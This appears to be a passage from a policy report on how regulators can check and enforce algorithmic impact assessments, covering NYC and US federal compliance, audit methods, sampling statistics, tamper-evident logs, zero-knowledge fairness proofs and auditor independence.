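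The city has since put more money and staff into the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new research division that can support complex investigations. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. But his early priorities also include prices and subscriptions, and it is not yet clear how much of the new effort will go into hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but does not strengthen enforcement of Local Law 144.

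The city has had similar problems with its own systems. A separate review by the Comptroller found that, as of April 2026, the city still had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies used, and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will evaluate these tools' risks and take public complaints, was due by June. By late summer the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing further.

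### US federal agencies after the April deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices that M-25-21, the White House memorandum on their use of AI, requires for high-impact uses. Agencies had to stop any use that did not comply. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and read their updated inventories for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

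| Result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fields completed | Veterans Affairs filled in nine fields on compliance for its 90 high-impact uses in operation |
| Practices missing | NASA had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use; the State Department gave no information on appeals for two |
| Use withdrawn or moved back | Veterans Affairs retired four uses or returned them to the stage before launch; the State Department retired one |
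| Use reclassified | The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled one use as not high-impact; the Energy Department relabelled two |
| Practice waived | The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos |
| No public update | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security |

Even the best of these results is limited evidence. Veterans Affairs uses high-impact AI to help review colonoscopies and breast examinations. A completed field records that the department tested such a system but doesn't include the test itself. NASA told reporters that its high-impact use had the proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the monitoring procedures as unfinished.

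The missing updates matter because of how the agencies use AI. Homeland Security officers, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The department may have done the required work without publishing it. A partial government shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days was also limiting its operations. But the memorandum had given agencies a year to prepare, and many of its practices resembled requirements in place since March 2024.

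In September 2026, an inspector general, an independent watchdog within the US government, checked the documentation behind the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) entries. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector examined five uses of AI and found documents describing the tests for only one. Managers said staff had checked the data for the systems but had not made it a priority to document or standardise these checks.

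A fifth possibility is that the IRS did the checks but cannot show them, which an outsider could easily mistake for a missing assessment. The finding comes from a small sample of five uses and concerns only tests of data quality. Still, without records the IRS cannot repeat a check after the data change, and its managers accepted that better records would probably improve decisions about risk.

The IRS also said that "as of November 2026" it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already using. That is seven months after the April deadline. The IRS should have suspended any of these systems that had no assessment by the deadline, unless it had a waiver.

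### Avoidance by reclassification

An agency can improve its compliance rate without doing any more assessments. Suppose it has ten high-impact uses and has assessed six, a rate of 60 per cent. If it relabels the other four as not high-impact, the rate rises to 100 per cent, but the people affected by those four uses are no better protected.

An agency can also be right to change a label. The Energy Department's two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants. If staff use them to draft emails, the AI is not the "principal basis" for decisions about anybody's rights, so the original label was probably too cautious. But if a manager uses the assistant to rank job applicants, that use is probably high-impact. Readers therefore can't tell whether a label is correct from an inventory entry that gives only the product's name.

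The Environmental Protection Agency's change is similarly hard to judge. It concerned a system for managing records, which could affect someone's rights if staff rely on it to find the evidence for a decision, but otherwise sounds harmless. FedScoop also reports that the Los Alamos search tool had a waiver it didn't need, because the Energy Department had classified the tool as not high-impact. This suggests confusion more than avoidance.

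Retiring a system is different because a system that is out of use cannot harm anyone. If Veterans Affairs withdrew its four systems because they could not meet the requirements, the deadline worked as intended. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet them. Moving a system back to the pre-launch stage has the same effect only if staff stop using it.

The clearest dispute over a classification involves a system similar to the benefits agency's fraud score. In January 2026, the Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found the pilot was missing from its AI inventory. Although the model could flag loans as fraudulent, managers said that the use was not high-impact, which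 the inspector general disputed.

A use can fall within the memorandum's definition even if a person makes the final decision, so pointing to that person, as the managers and the benefits agency might, is not enough on its own to exclude a use. The Small Business Administration also had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so its managers did not base their answer on a consistent test. The agency has since agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include creating such a process and recording every use of AI in its inventory.

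This case also shows that an agency's inventory can list no high-impact uses even when the agency has some. In April, the Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified none. The inspector general found that it did have uses to assess, after questioning staff and looking for systems that were not on the list.

Reclassification may become an issue in Europe too once the high-risk rules take effect, because whether a system is exempt as a narrow procedural aid can also depend on how much staff rely on its output.

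### Canada's published assessments

Canadian departments must publish their assessments on a single government portal, so outsiders can at least count them. When the federal government launched its register of AI systems in November 2025, the register listed more than 400 systems, but the portal held only a few dozen assessments.

The gap does not show that Canadian departments skipped hundreds of assessments. A tool that only translates documents, for example, is outside Canada's directive on automated decisions. Departments may also have listed systems that were still in development, whose assessments were not yet due for publication. To calculate a compliance rate, somebody would have to go through the register, decide which systems the directive covers, and look for each one's assessment on the portal. Even then, they would be relying on descriptions from the departments, which have an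 interest in making a system sound like an administrative aid.

Publishing assessments lets outsiders find the fourth failure, an assessment that is wrong. For example, anyone can question the low rating for economic impact in the Employment Insurance assessment because the department published its reasons along with the rating. In New York, outsiders have to find the document before they can question it.

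### Why silence in incident records proves little

Researchers can also look for missing monitoring by starting from known harms. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They began with 1,365 records and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the reports for words suggesting monitoring, notification, investigation or withdrawal, and compared the results with three sets of rules, including the EU AI Act.

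In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the Act requires of providers, and it classified these incidents as non-compliant. It found no sign of a data protection impact assessment in 99.6 per cent.

The 77.1 per cent is best read as the share of public reports that contain no sign of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Most of the organisations in those reports cannot have broken Article 72, because it did not apply to them. The Act dates from 2024, and its high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. The duty also covers only providers of high-risk systems within the reach of EU law, whereas the study calculated its figure from all 480 incidents, which come from many countries.

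Even where a duty applies, the reports would often not mention it. A newspaper report about a mistaken fraud flag that led to an eviction will describe the claimant, the debt and the agency's apology, but is unlikely to describe the provider's monitoring plan, which is usually not public. The study treats similar silence about data protection duties more cautiously. It considered the General Data Protection Regulation applicable to 219 incidents and placed 92.2 per cent of them in the category "insufficient evidence".

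Incident records also leave out the cases in which monitoring worked. Suppose that 1,000 systems develop a fault, that half of their providers monitor them, and that monitoring catches nine in ten of those faults before they become public. If all the other faults become public, there will be 50 incidents from monitored systems and 500 from unmonitored ones. If a fifth of the reports about monitored systems mention the monitoring, 540 of the 550 public incidents, or 98 per cent, will show no evidence of monitoring, even though half of the providers carried it out.

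Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents in the study through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts brought the rest to light. Mumtaz and colleagues classified 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3 per cent of the others, and suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance. But they used two criteria to judge compliance, and one was how the incident was detected. Incidents found through internal monitoring would therefore tend to be classified as compliant, so much of the difference follows from how the study defined compliance.

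The researchers acknowledge that the database under-represents problems that organisations fix quietly, and that the 24 cases may come from organisations that were already better run. They also recommend checking the automated classification against expert judgement. Until someone does, the study is more useful as evidence about who exposes harm. Someone other than the organisation's own monitoring staff exposed the harm in 95 per cent of the incidents that became public.

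## How can a regulator check that an assessment was done and is accurate?

The benefits agency wrote its own impact assessment, so a regulator checking it needs evidence the agency did not choose. The table lists seven methods, starting with the one that relies most on what the agency reports. The later methods cost more, so a regulator will usually use them on only a few of the organizations it oversees and apply the earlier ones to all of them.

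| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | How an organisation can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed form or signed statement | A named person made a claim by a certain date | Whether the claim is true | Use vague wording; choose a signatory who knows little |
| Public register | Which systems the organisation admits to using | Systems that nobody entered | Describe a scoring system as an administrative aid |
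| Documents and logs | What staff wrote and software recorded at the time | Work that nobody recorded | Write documents afterwards; bury the useful ones |
| Interviews | Whether staff know and follow the safeguards | Patterns that no single employee sees | Select and rehearse the staff |
| Repeated calculation | Whether the reported figures follow from the data | Errors in the data | Hand over selected records |
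| Independent test | How the system treats the tester's cases | What staff do with the output | Recognise the tests and treat them differently |
| Inspector on site | Everyday practice between audits | Problems outside the inspector's expertise | Move decisions elsewhere; win the inspector over |

### Forms, signatures and registers

A form costs little to process, and the regulator can see at once which agencies have not sent one. Specific questions make it harder for an agency to bluff. An agency can answer "yes" to "Have you compared error rates between groups?" after a glance at a chart. If it must report the version of the score, the number of honest claimants with irregular earnings and how many of them the system flagged, it has to do the calculation or invent figures that an inspector can later compare with the log.

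Filing also makes backdating harder. The agency can change the date on its own copy of an assessment, but not the date the regulator received it. If the log shows the first live score on 3 March and the assessment arrived on 20 April, the agency will need other evidence that it finished the assessment before launch.

California requires an executive to swear to the company's filing, which makes that executive personally responsible and gives them a reason to question the staff who did the work. But an executive who signs a wrong report believing it is correct does not commit perjury. A signature is therefore better evidence that the company did an assessment than that its figures are right.

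Under the AI Act, public bodies that use systems listed in Annex III must register that use in an EU database and include a summary of what their fundamental rights impact assessment found. Entries for policing and migration go into a section that the public cannot see. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, authorities can use the database to decide which systems to check among those that providers have classified as not high-risk. A provider's failure to register a high-risk system is itself a breach.

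A register is much more useful if the regulator has a second list to compare it with. EU product law lets authorities ask a supplier about its distribution network and the quantities it has sold. Suppose the software company has sold the fraud score to 60 public agencies, and the authority has received 41 assessments. Some of the other 19 agencies may not have started using the score yet, but the authority can now contact them to check.

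### Model inventories in banking

Bank supervisors have long asked for something more detailed than a register. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have those models challenged by people who had not built them. Canada's version is *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises the country's banks and insurers. It will take effect on 1 May 2027.

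A bank should regularly search the whole business for models, including those it bought from vendors, and rate the risk of each. For every model whose risk is more than negligible, the inventory records:

- the version and the date it went into use;
- the owner, developer, reviewer and approver;
- the data sources and any other models or systems it depends on;
- the approved uses and known limitations;
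- the date of the latest review, the date of the next one, and the monitoring status.

A supervisor can use these entries to find contradictions without understanding how the model works. For example, the latest review may cover version 3 when the bank runs version 5, or a manager may be setting credit limits with a model approved only for marketing. The bank also keeps retired models in the inventory for a time, so it can't hide a troublesome model by switching it off the week before an inspection.

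The reviewer must be independent of the model's developers but can work for the same bank. Reviewers examine the model's purpose, data and performance, and confirm or challenge its risk rating. The Canadian government doesn't require this kind of review for systems rated Level I on its own questionnaire for automated decisions. OSFI also lists events that should prompt a new review, such as drift, a new data source or a result that crosses a monitoring threshold. During consultation, banks asked for more specific guidance on vendors' black-box models. OSFI replied that such models need validation and monitoring in proportion to their risk. It also said each institution should set its own criteria for deciding when a self-learning model has materially changed.

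Banking is an imperfect precedent for protecting the public, because OSFI defines model risk as harm to the institution, such as financial loss or damage to its reputation. A model that wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from a small minority may cost the bank very little. OSFI does expect banks to consider bias and the effects on customers, but a bank could follow the guideline closely and still spend most of its effort on models that might lose it money. Banks also decide which models to exempt as negligible risk, although they must approve and track those exemptions.

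A regulator of benefits or hiring systems could adopt the same kind of inventory and base the ratings on harm to claimants or applicants. In the EU, this approach would be simplest to apply to banks, because the AI Act generally makes financial supervisors the market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services.

### How many organisations to inspect

Suppose 1,000 organisations must complete an assessment, and a share p of them have not done so properly. If the regulator picks n organisations at random and always recognises a violation, then:

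chance of finding at least one violator = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula treats each pick as independent. In a small population, the true chance is slightly higher because the regulator does not inspect the same organisation twice.

| Share that violates | 10 inspections | 30 inspections | 60 inspections | 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% | 99% |
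| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violator, the regulator needs roughly 3 ÷ p inspections, where p is the share of organisations that violate the rule. A small team can manage the 29 inspections needed if a tenth of organisations violate it, or the 59 needed if a twentieth do.

Measuring how common violations are takes far more inspections. If 29 inspections find three violators, or about 10 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2 to 27 per cent, so the regulator can't tell whether violations are rare or widespread. Estimating a share of around 10 per cent to within two percentage points would take about 865 inspections in a very large population, or about 464 in a population of 1,000 organisations. If 29 random inspections find no violators,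 the regulator can be fairly confident that fewer than a tenth of organisations violate the rule, but 50 of the 1,000 could still be violating it.

Inspectors also miss violations. If a tenth of organisations violate the rule and inspectors recognise only half of the violations, 29 inspections have a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the measured rate will be about 5 per cent instead of 10. The regulator can estimate how much its inspectors miss by sending a second team to some of the same organisations, although both teams may overlook the same violations.

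The calculation works only if every organisation the rule covers could be selected. New York's checks covered only employers that had published audits, so they could not show how many others had not. Suppliers' sales records and public contracts would make a better list to select from.

Inspections that follow complaints will usually find more violators per visit than random ones, but their results do not apply to organisations nobody complained about. A regulator that can carry out 100 inspections could choose 30 organisations at random and use complaints and unusual filings to choose the other 70.

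Inspectors can use the same formula inside one organisation. If they trace 50 randomly chosen flagged claims through the payment software, they have a 99 per cent chance of finding a delay that affects one flagged claim in ten. For a delay that affects one in a hundred, the chance is only 39 per cent.

### Documents, data and source code

Once the market surveillance authority has chosen the benefits agency, it can demand evidence from both the agency and the software company. Article 74 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has separate rules for access to data and access to code. The authority gets full access to the provider's documentation and to the datasets the provider used to train, validate and test the high-risk system if its work requires them. The provider can give this access remotely.

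Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documentation, or those checks must have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets, but a company can use the last condition to delay access by insisting that the authority has other checks left to try.

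The restriction on code may matter less than it seems. In a machine-learning system, the code often just runs a model, and what the model has learned is in its weights, the numbers set by training. An inspector could read every line of code without discovering that the system treats having several employers as a sign of fraud, and would find this out faster by running test claims through the system.

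The datasets in Article 74 are those the provider used to develop the system, so the authority needs the agency's logs, investigation results and payment records to find out what happened to claimants. It can request these under its general powers, which the AI Act extends to deployers. Those powers also allow it to inspect premises unannounced. The authority can also obtain a product under a cover identity and take it apart, which is more useful for software that anyone can buy than for a score sold only to public agencies.

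The 2024 text of Article 77 let bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request any documentation that the Act requires for Annex III systems, if they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether somebody's rights were infringed, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that these bodies should request documents from the market surveillance authority instead of directly from companies and agencies. This would save companies from answering several regulators, but an equality body's inquiry would depend on how busy the other authority is.

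In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the Commission must also designate testing support structures, which give authorities technical advice on request and could help one that employs no data scientists. But if the fraud score depends on a general-purpose model, only the Commission can use the Act's powers to evaluate that model, including through its source code, so a national authority has to ask the Commission to step in.

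Records made during an assessment are usually better evidence than a polished report. If the agency considered continuing payments during investigations, somebody probably wrote an email about the cost. A 90-page assessment with no drafts, meeting notes or recorded disagreement might be the work of a consultant who never spoke to the investigators. Missing records don't prove that checks were skipped, however, because staff may have done them without documenting them, as at the US Internal Revenue Service.

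### Interviews and repeated calculations

Interviews are a good way to find where practice differs from the written procedure. Suppose the assessment states that a flag never delays a payment. An inspector can ask five investigators, separately, what happens to the payment when they open a flagged file. If three say it stops, the inspector knows which payment records to request. The inspector should pick the five from a staff list, because the agency is likely to choose the people who wrote the procedure.

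Interviews are much weaker evidence about error rates, because each investigator sees too few cases to notice a difference between groups. Managers may know the overall figures but not where they came from.

An inspector can fill this gap by recalculating the rate of wrongful flags for each group from the agency's records and comparing the results with the assessment. This would have exposed the New York audits in which the selection rate did not match the counts in the same table. Recalculation doesn't show whether an investigator recorded an honest mistake as fraud, so the inspector should also reread some of the original files.

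### What the first Digital Services Act audits tested

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms and search engines to have their algorithms audited every year by independent auditors and to pass the reports to the European Commission. It does not prescribe the tests. The evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but there is no fixed threshold for any of these.

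*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four audit reports from the first round, published in late 2024. Of the two accounting firms involved, EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The firms tested compliance with the same legal duties in very different ways.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes over the whole period |
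| No advertising based on profiling to users who are, with reasonable certainty, minors | Reported that the platform sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors because of an open EU case |
| No advertising based on profiling with sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether the platform blocked forbidden keywords |

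The choice of test could decide the result. A platform setting that has no effect would pass under the method EY used for Facebook and Instagram, but the method it used for YouTube should reveal the problem. Similarly, a 14-year-old who claims to be 19 would not count as a minor under the Facebook report's definition, although most people would say the rule should protect such children.

Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not gather enough evidence, while YouTube received positive conclusions on some claims for which the public report gave no supporting statistics. Four reports from two firms are too few to show a general pattern, and the confidential versions may contain the missing figures. Still, if admitting that evidence is weak leads to a worse result, platforms have a reason to prefer an auditor who examines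 the evidence less closely.

Both firms followed an assurance standard that borrows its techniques from financial auditing: inspecting records, watching staff at work, asking questions, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating procedures. These techniques work best when a control that functions today will probably function tomorrow, but a recommendation system can change several times between the auditor's visit and the report's publication.

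Auditors also have to be careful with a system's explanations of its own output. According to an earlier study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding behavioural tests, in which bots or people act as ordinary users while researchers record what the platform shows them. In their example, one set of accounts has ages from 14 to 17 and another has ages from 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests in both sets. Each account watches videos for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers count the advertisements that match its interests. Researchers can run these tests without the platform's cooperation and repeat them throughout the year.

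Solarova and colleagues' way of interpreting the result is less convincing. They would conclude that the platform profiles minors if the minors do not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults. With only a few accounts, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the platform might fail because the sample was too small. An advertisement for a game beside a video about games may also have been chosen because of the video, not the viewer's history. It would be fairer to decide beforehand how large a difference to expect and use enough accounts to detect it. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current tests of this kind are hard to build, often unrealistic and difficult to replicate.

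The benefits regulator could test the fraud score with pairs of invented claims that are identical except for the number of employers. If the score rises sharply with a second employer, the regulator has direct evidence of how the model behaves. The regulator would still need the records and interviews to find out what investigators do with a high score and whether the agency stops the payment.

### How an organisation can mislead an auditor

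The software company could give the auditor a test copy of the agency's system with different weights or a higher threshold. Less obviously, it could make the live system recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory conditions and switched on the full emission controls. US regulators said in 2015 that some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had become suspicious after measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

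A scoring system could detect test claims from clues such as twenty new claims from one internet address or earnings in suspiciously round numbers. The tester can make detection harder by using copies of real claims and submitting them among ordinary ones over several weeks. In a benefits system, this requires legal authority and a reliable way to stop payments to invented claimants.

Selecting data requires no change to the software. In the earlier invented example, the system wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of honest claimants with irregular earnings and about 0.8 per cent of other honest claimants. Suppose an auditor asks the agency for a random sample of 10,000 honest claims.

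| Honest claimants in the sample | Number | Wrongly flagged, real sample | Wrongly flagged, doctored sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings | 2,000 | 91 | 16 |
| Others | 8,000 | 61 | 61 |

The agency only has to replace 75 flagged claims, less than 1 per cent of the sample, with unflagged ones from the same group. Both groups then have an error rate of about 0.8 per cent. The sample still has the right size and share of claimants with irregular earnings, so a routine check of its make-up would find nothing wrong. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) that an organisation can make such a sample very hard to distinguish from an unbiased one.

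The best defence is for the auditor to draw the sample, by taking the full list of claim numbers from the payment software, picking 10,000 at random and asking for those records. Comparing totals also helps. In the doctored sample, 77 of the 10,000 honest claimants were wrongly flagged, which implies about 760 among all 99,000. If the investigators' own caseload includes 1,500 baseless investigations, the sample accounts for only about half of them.

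### Hashes and tamper-evident logs

Cryptography can stop an organisation from changing its evidence after learning what the auditor wants. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same code.

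A commitment to a model works as follows:

1. The company combines the model file, the threshold and a secret random number, and calculates the hash.
2. It sends the hash to the regulator before the system goes into use. The hash does not reveal the model.
3. During an audit, the company hands over the file, the threshold and the random number.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation. If the codes match, these are the files to which the company committed.

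The agency can commit to its claim records in a similar way. It calculates a hash for each record, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single code remains. The auditor chooses which records to see only after receiving that code. To prove that a record was in the original collection of 100,000, the agency supplies the record and 17 hashes, typically 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total. The agency therefore cannot swap records after learning which ones the auditor picked.

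An auditor can test whether the agency uses the committed model by rerunning a random sample of logged claims through the committed file. The commitment alone does not prove this. If the agency secretly used another model for 5 per cent of claims and the scores on those claims differ, a sample of 59 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The auditor should compare exact scores, because two models may agree on nearly every flag. If only one in ten of the secretly scored claims had a different flag, an auditor comparing only flags would need about 600 claims for the same chance.

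A tamper-evident log reveals changes to the order or content of recorded events. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short code computed from its content, so anyone who edits an entry from March must also change every later entry. If the agency sends the latest hash to the regulator every evening and then edits a March entry in July, the log will no longer match the hashes the regulator holds. Web browsers such as Chrome rely on public logs built on the same principle to expose wrongly issued security certificates.

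The log needs negligible computing power. An ordinary laptop can calculate the hashes for all the agency's 100,000 yearly claims in seconds, and the regulator stores one short code a day. Most of the effort goes into connecting old payment software to the log and making sure every system records its events.

An unaltered log can still be inaccurate or incomplete. An investigator may enter "fraud" for an honest claimant, somebody may score claims in a spreadsheet that the log doesn't cover, or the agency may log one score and act on another. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with sources outside the agency's scoring software, such as bank transfers, letters to claimants and the investigators' caseload.

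### Zero-knowledge proofs of fairness

A company may be willing to have its model checked but not to show it to anyone. A zero-knowledge proof lets it prove that a calculation on its data gave a certain result, without revealing the data.

1. The company commits to the model and the agency commits to the claim records.
2. The regulator specifies the statement to be proved, such as "the rates of wrongful flags in the two groups differ by less than one percentage point".
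3. The company's software turns the whole calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, and produces a proof that it carried out every step correctly on the committed files.
4. The regulator's software checks the proof. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing.

In this example, the company needs the claim records to produce the proof, unless it and the agency also use a technique for computing jointly on data that each keeps secret from the other.

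Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, although the amount needed has fallen quickly. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, and estimated that earlier methods would have been about 10,000 times slower. The system saves time by calculating an upper limit on the model's unfairness from its weights and some summary figures about the inputs, rather than proving the result for each individual case. As a result, a fair model can fail if the limit is much higher than its actual unfairness. A fraud-scoring model with a few thousand parameters should be much easier, but the largest language models are thousands of times bigger than the one in this test.

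The proof can also be valid when its inputs are false. If the agency had committed to the doctored sample of 10,000 claims before anybody asked for it, the company could have produced a valid proof that the sample's error rates were almost equal, even though 75 wrongful flags were missing from it. A proof also can't establish that the irregular-earnings group was the right one to examine, or that the proven model is the one scoring today's claims.

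These proofs add fairly little for an EU authority that can already demand the data and test the system. They could be more useful to those without such powers, like a small town comparing suppliers or a claimants' association that wants evidence the company will not publish. Hashes and logs are cheaper and help every auditor, so it makes sense to require them first.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who speaks up

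An auditor can have all the evidence and still write a lenient report to keep the client. Platforms covered by the Digital Services Act select and pay their own auditors. To protect the auditors' independence, the law bans fees that depend on the result, limits other work for the same client, and allows an auditor to stay for no more than ten years in a row. An auditor whose first report is harsh could still lose up to nine more years of fees. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives that have received little attention.

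The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured pollution at some plants to check the reports. Under the new arrangement, the share of plants that auditors falsely reported as compliant fell by 80 per cent.

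The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Measuring smoke twice is also easier than agreeing on whether a fraud score is fair. But a regulator of AI systems could copy all the main features. Organisations would pay into a fund, the regulator would assign the auditor, and a second auditor would repeat a randomly chosen tenth of the audits using the original records.

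Employees sometimes know about problems that auditors don't think to ask about. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents showing that the company's recommendation system promoted divisive content. At the benefits agency, a data analyst might know that a manager left a comparison of error rates out of the assessment. If the analyst tells an inspector, the inspector can request that file by name instead of searching through thousands.

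The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive prohibits retaliation, such as dismissal, and allows them to report directly to an authority. This protection is less reassuring in a team of three, where colleagues can guess who made the report. Whistleblowers also have to know that something is wrong, and staff at the agency and the software company may each have only part of the information. An authority should treat a report as a lead and confirm it from records, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

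Claimants can supply evidence too. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, for most Annex III systems, a person significantly affected by a decision that relied on the system can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. An authority can collect these explanations and compare them with the assessment. If the score is decisive according to the explanations but only one factor among many according to the assessment, at least one of the two accounts is wrong.

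### Evaluators stationed inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the Act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports from developers of frontier models. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

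The draft concerns the most capable models, so it would not cover the benefits agency's fraud score. It is also far from becoming law, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. But a permanent inspector would address a weakness that audits of high-risk systems share. An evaluator who works in the building can watch a test while it runs, ask why the team abandoned an earlier one, and notice an update that nobody announced.

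The best-known precedent is nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. They walk through the plant, attend meetings and read maintenance records. Even so, in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the damage developed. The operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator about the plant's condition.

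An on-site inspector needs the authority to look at anything and the technical knowledge to recognise a problem. At an AI company, the inspector may depend on the developers to explain the tools, and may hope to work for the company later at a much higher salary. Rotating inspectors regularly reduces their attachment to the company, but each new inspector needs months to learn how it works. Companies also have legitimate worries about trade secrets and security, since an inspector with access to every model would be an attractive target for spies.

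For high-risk systems, cost is the bigger obstacle. A country with 500 public agencies that use scoring systems would need 500 inspectors to place one in each, and most would have little to do on an ordinary day. Unannounced visits would provide some of the same benefit for much less money. If ten inspectors each worked 44 weeks a year and spent two weeks per visit, they could visit 220 agencies a year and reach each agency about once every two years and three months. The regulator could also station an inspector permanently at each of the few software companies that supply most of the agencies, because one unannounced update from such a company can affect claimants across the country.

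## How can a regulator make sure that findings are acted on?

A law can require an organisation to study a harm, such as the benefits agency's sixfold gap in needless investigations, without requiring it to prevent that harm. US environmental law, the model for algorithmic impact assessments, works this way.

In the 1980s, the US Forest Service considered allowing a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. Its environmental study had almost 150 pages and 12 appendices. The state's game department warned that the local herd of mule deer could shrink by more than half, while the Forest Service put the possible loss at 15 per cent. The study listed ways to protect the deer, such as zoning to keep buildings off their winter range, but most of these depended on action by the county and the state. The Forest Service decided to issue a permit for 16 lifts and 8,200 skiers. Opponents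 sued, and an appeals court ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act obliged agencies to reduce the harm they had found.

In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that the statute "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had to discuss possible safeguards in enough detail for readers to judge the harm, but it did not have to adopt any. It could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd.

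The judges still expected the process to influence decisions, because officials learn about a harm before they commit money, and publication alerts other bodies that could act. HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of the state's history, reports that the Sandy Butte project stalled for financial and logistical reasons and was abandoned in 1995, so it is poor evidence for or against the judges' view.

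Other US laws require a particular result. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the environmental statute with the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are not likely to jeopardise a protected species' survival.

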